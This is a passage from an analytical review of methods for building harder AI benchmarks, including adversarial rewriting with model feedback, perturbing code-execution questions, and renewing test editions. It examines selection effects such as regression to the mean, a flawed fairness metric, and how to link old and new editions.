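Inconsistency on the new questions was about twice that on the original ones. This comparison slightly overstates the search's effect, because the evaluator started from the ten original questions with the least consistent forecasts. As with the attackers in the previous section, the results depended heavily on which model was the evaluator. GPT-4o's average inconsistency was 0.33 on questions written by Llama 3.1 70B and 0.62 on questions written by DeepSeek-R1, a stronger reasoning model.

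Brown and colleagues also took questions written for one model and gave them to others. Questions that were hard for strong models, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, were generally hard for weaker ones too. The exception was OpenAI's o1-mini, which did well on standard tests. Forecasting questions written for it were easier than those written for much weaker models. Brown and colleagues suspect that o1-mini was a poor forecaster. If so, an evaluator should choose a source model that is good at the task, regardless of its general ability. All these models were available at the same time, so the results don't show whether the questions stayed hard for later releases.

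A question can also be hard for every model because it is faulty. One published example is about the shape of a falling raindrop, and the options include both a hamburger bun and "different shapes". Large drops look like buns but small ones are round, so either answer is defensible. Brown and colleagues had 20 people check 20 of the questions about misconceptions, and a majority agreed with the judge model on all of them. But if 14% of all such questions were faulty, a sample of 20 would still contain none about 5% of the time.

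### ArenaBencher: scoring each rewrite on several models

A question writer that sees only one model's mistakes may fit the test to that model. Liu, Dineen and colleagues (2025), in *ARENABENCHER*, tried to avoid this by rewriting an existing test with feedback from several models. For each item, the procedure is:

1. GPT-4o describes the ability that the item tests.
2. GPT-4o writes five new versions of the item, and checks that each has a correct answer and tests the same ability.
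3. The program draws about √K of the K models in the pool, here three out of six, and runs them on the valid versions. It draws each model about equally often.
4. It keeps the three versions with the highest average loss and shows them to GPT-4o as examples for the next round.
5. After three rounds, the version with the highest loss replaces the original item.

Liu and colleagues judge the new test by four criteria. *Difficulty* and *separability* have the same definitions as in AutoBencher. *Alignment* is the share of items that a judge model considers to test the original ability. *Fairness* measures how evenly the failures are spread over the models. If model k fails c_k of the N items and the average number of failures is c̄, then

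$$\text{fairness} = 1 - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{|c_k-\bar c|}{N}$$

But c_k/N is model k's error rate, and error rates differ from their mean by exactly as much as accuracies do. The sum is therefore the separability, and fairness is one minus separability, so no rewrite can improve both. On GSM8K, a set of primary-school mathematics problems, fairness rose from 84.8% to 87.8% while separability fell from 15.2% to 12.2%. Separability also fell on the other two tests, one of common sense and one of harmful requests, although the paper's abstract claims that it improved.

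This formula gives a worse score whenever a test separates good models from bad ones, so it doesn't really measure fairness. Evaluators should worry more about the bias described earlier, where a test puts its own source model at a disadvantage, which the formula can't detect.

The new versions were harder for the six models, which had between one and seven billion parameters. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K in per cent. "Tuned" marks models trained to follow instructions.

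| Model | Original | Rewritten, one feedback model per item | Rewritten, three feedback models per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, tuned | 90.1 | 63.7 | 58.6 |
| Qwen3 4B | 87.8 | 63.7 | 52.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, tuned | 78.3 | 43.7 | 38.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 74.1 | 41.3 | 26.4 |
| Mistral 7B, tuned | 52.2 | 46.2 | 39.4 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 44.4 | 22.1 | 12.9 |

Mistral lost much less than the others and moved from fifth place to third. Liu and colleagues take the larger falls in the last column as a sign that feedback from several models finds weaknesses they share. That may be right, but all six models were in the feedback pool. With one feedback model per item, each model's feedback was used to choose about a sixth of the versions in any round, and with three it was used to choose half. The models may have done worse in the last column because the program selected more of the items against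 them. Testing a seventh model from outside the pool would settle this.

Three annotators checked 100 of the rewritten mathematics problems and judged 96 correct and 95 true to the original aim. Liu and colleagues also show a failed rewrite that GPT-4o had both produced and approved. It left out a time limit, which made the problem unsolvable, and added a division that the original did not require.

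### SWE-FLUX: running the code to get the answer

Running a program is a more reliable way to check an answer than asking a judge model. Suppose a program doubles a number until it exceeds 100, and the question is how many doublings it makes. If the number starts at 3, the answer is 6. If the evaluator changes only the starting number, to 7, running the program gives the new answer, 4.

*Can LLMs Reason About Runtime Behavior?* (Taherkhani, Abdollahi et al., 2026) did this with real software. Its benchmark, SWE-FLUX, has 480 questions about what happens when particular tests run on 12 large Python projects, such as which lines execute or what value a variable takes. The models can read the project's files but not run the code. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did best, with 37.7% correct. Scoring requires an exact match, but this rarely caused a failure. Of GPT-5.4's 299 wrong answers, only 2% were correct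 but in the wrong format, and 5% were near misses.

For the perturbation experiment, Taherkhani and colleagues took 58 questions that GPT-5.4 had answered correctly, limiting the number from each project and each kind of question. A language model proposed new inputs for each test, and the program ran the changed test to get the new correct answer. GPT-5.4 then answered the question for the changed test. If it was still right, the proposing model received a summary of what had changed and suggested other inputs, up to a fixed number of times. The search stopped when GPT-5.4 made a mistake. If it never did, the program kept the version whose behaviour differed most from the original.

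The program obtained valid new versions for 52 of the 58 questions. GPT-5.4 failed 30 of them without the feedback step and 33 with it. Its reported score is 25 out of 58 (43.1%), which seems to count the six questions without a valid version as correct. It got 19 of the 52 changed questions right, or 37%.

### Regression to the mean

Taherkhani and colleagues chose original questions that GPT-5.4 had answered correctly, so its score started at 100% and could not rise. The score would probably have fallen even if the new versions had been no harder. Cases selected for an extreme result usually give a less extreme one when measured again, because luck as well as ability contributed to the first result. Statisticians call this *regression to the mean*.

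Suppose a model can answer half of the possible versions of any question. An evaluator gives it one version of each of 100 questions, and it gets 50 right. The evaluator keeps those 50 questions and makes an equally hard new version of each. The model gets about 25 right. Its score on these questions has fallen from 100% to 50%, although neither the model nor the difficulty has changed. Earlier, a similar selection made failures disappear on a retest.

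More generally, let p be the share of equally hard versions of a question that the model can answer. Selecting questions it got right favours those with a high p, and its expected score on new versions is

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[p^2]}{\mathbb{E}[p]}$$

where E is the average over all the questions before selection. If the model can answer either every version of a question or none, the expected score is 100%. If p is the same for every question, it equals the model's ordinary accuracy. The true figure lies somewhere between the two.

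The table shows these limits for SWE-FLUX, in per cent. The 58 questions came more often from the easier kinds, so the second column weights each model's published accuracy on each kind by how many of the 58 are of that kind. Google's Gemma 4 31B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B were not used in the selection or the search.

| Model | All 480 questions | Same mix of kinds as the 58 | The 58 originals | After perturbation |
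|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 37.7 | 45 | 100.0 | 43.1 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 19.2 | 27 | 48.3 | 24.1 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 20.6 | 29 | 46.6 | 24.1 |

GPT-5.4's score after perturbation is close to its ordinary accuracy on questions of these kinds, so regression to the mean could account for nearly all of its 57-point fall. It probably accounts for less, since GPT-5.4 must be reliably good at some of these questions, and the search also kept looking for versions that it would fail. We can't separate the effect of the search from regression to the mean using the published figures.

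The falls of 24 and 22 points for the other two models are cleaner evidence. Whether these models had answered a question correctly played no part in choosing it, so the selection did not favour questions they had got right by luck. The search did not use their answers either. Taherkhani and colleagues conclude that the new versions expose weaknesses that different models share.

However, selection affects even these falls. Gemma and GPT-OSS scored almost 20 points higher on the 58 originals than on ordinary questions of the same kinds, so the questions GPT-5.4 got right were also unusually easy for them. Some of that ease probably came from the particular inputs, such as ones that made a loop run only twice, and would have disappeared with almost any other inputs. After perturbation, both models scored slightly below their ordinary level. The new versions are therefore harder than the questions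 they replaced, but there is little evidence that they are harder than the rest of the benchmark.

Running GPT-5.4 again on the 58 unchanged questions would show how much its answers vary by chance. Scoring it on the first valid version of each question, before any search, would isolate the effect of new inputs.

These figures are also imprecise because they are based on only 58 questions. The 95% confidence interval for GPT-5.4's 43.1% runs from about 31% to 56%, and for the other models' 24.1% from about 15% to 36%. The uncertainty of a fall depends on how many questions a model got wrong at first and right afterwards, which the paper doesn't report. If a model's results on the two versions of a question were unrelated, the interval for Gemma's fall would run from about 7 to 41 points. Even in the least favourable case, both models' falls are slightly more than two standard errors, so chance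 alone is unlikely to explain them. The size of the effect is much less certain. Because both models answered the same questions, the second result also adds less evidence than an independent test would.

### Whether the new edition tests the same ability

SWE-FLUX changes only the inputs, so a new version tests much the same skill as the old one. *MetaBench-Harness* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) allows more freedom by letting Claude Sonnet 5 rewrite both the tasks and the instructions for producing them, over ten rounds for programming and five for competition mathematics.

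One programming task began as a puzzle: given a list of non-zero numbers, find a second list so that the products of matching items add up to zero. By the fifth round, the model instead had to find an invalid answer that a faulty checking program would accept. By the ninth, the fault appeared only when three conditions held at once. Chen and colleagues count this as progress because the task now requires more skills. But a model could be good at constructing lists and bad at finding faults in code, so a lower score on the later version doesn't show that it is worse at the original puzzle.

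The quality checks are also less reassuring than the paper suggests. Claude Opus 5 judged whether each task was well formed, tested the intended ability and had a scoring program that was hard to fool. Only 70% of the tasks in the last round passed all three checks, and the average over all rounds was below 50%. Human reviewers agreed with Opus just 68% of the time on whether a task tested the intended ability.

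An evaluator can use the scores to check whether the old and new items test the same ability. If they do, models that do well on one set should usually do well on the other. AutoBencher's novelty term instead favours topics on which the ranking of models differs from the one that older tests predict. That makes sense for finding unexpected weaknesses, but an evaluator producing next year's edition of the same test should remove the term or reverse its sign.

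### Which items to keep

Chen and colleagues give explicit rules for renewing a test. Two models, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4, attempt every task, and a task is too easy if their average score is at least 85% or both pass. If their scores differ by 10 points or less, the task doesn't distinguish between them. Chen and colleagues also group related tasks into families, with a target average score between 25% and 65%. After each round, the system leaves a family unchanged, makes it harder, or replaces it. Every new task needs a scoring program that accepts a known right answer, rejects a wrong one and reports an error for a badly formatted one.

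A score in the target range doesn't prove that a task is good. In the first round of the programming test, Sonnet averaged 30% and GPT-5.4 averaged 26%, but 121 of the 180 attempts had failed because of formatting, such as explanation around the answer. Both averages were within the range, so an evaluator who applied the rules without reading the failures would have kept the broken tasks. In the second round, with the scoring corrected, Sonnet reached 95%.

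These rules also remove any trend from the scores, because if an evaluator replaces every task that becomes too easy, the average stays between 25% and 65% however much the models improve. To tell whether the models have improved, the evaluator needs some link between one edition and the next.

### Linking one edition to the next

The most direct way to link editions of a test is to run the old models on the new edition. Chen and colleagues did this with models that were not used in the search, and their results show why a link is necessary. The table gives pass rates in per cent on each original test and its last edition.

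| Model | Mathematics, original | Mathematics, last | Programming, original | Programming, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 90.0 | 53.3 | 93.5 | 85.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 90.0 | 33.3 | 78.8 | 77.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 83.3 | 16.7 | 79.9 | 58.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 (used in the search) | 73.3 | 63.3 | 83.5 | 83.9 |

If Kimi's successor scored 70% on the last mathematics edition, that would be an improvement on Kimi's 53.3% on the same edition, even though it would look like a serious decline from Kimi's original 90%.

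Adding a fixed number of points to every score on the new edition would not correct for the change of edition, because Kimi scored 37 points lower on the new edition than on the old one, DeepSeek 57 and Gemini 67. Some of that variation is chance, since each edition has only 30 problems. The safest comparison is between a model and its predecessor on the same items.

If the old model was the source model for the new edition, as GPT-5.4 was in SWE-FLUX, the bias against source models will make almost any successor look better. A model may instead have an advantage on items it wrote. Sonnet wrote the mathematics problems and lost only 10 points on them, far less than the three outside models lost. Li and colleagues looked for this kind of advantage in AutoBencher and did not find it, since Claude 3 Opus did better than GPT-4 on the questions GPT-4 had written.

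If an old commercial model is no longer available, the evaluator has to rely on items that appear in both editions. Suppose an old model scored 75% on the first edition and its successor scores 60% on the second, which has 2,000 items, including 400 from the first. On those 400, the successor scores 80% and the old model scored 70%, so the successor's lower total comes from the new items, on which it scores 55%.

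This conclusion holds only if the shared items are still a fair test. If they have been public for a year, the successor may have seen them in training. An evaluator who can still run the old model can check this with the 1,600 new items. If the old model scores 45% on them, the successor leads by 10 points on both sets, which supports the conclusion. If the old model scores 54%, the successor leads by only one point on the new items, and much of its improvement on the shared items may come from memorisation.

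Items kept under rules like Chen and colleagues' are poor links between test editions on their own. The system keeps the item families that are moderately hard for its two models and changes or replaces the rest, so the shared items don't represent the old edition. Choosing the linking items at random before seeing any scores would avoid this. An evaluator should also store the easy items removed from the test, to check later models for negative flips.
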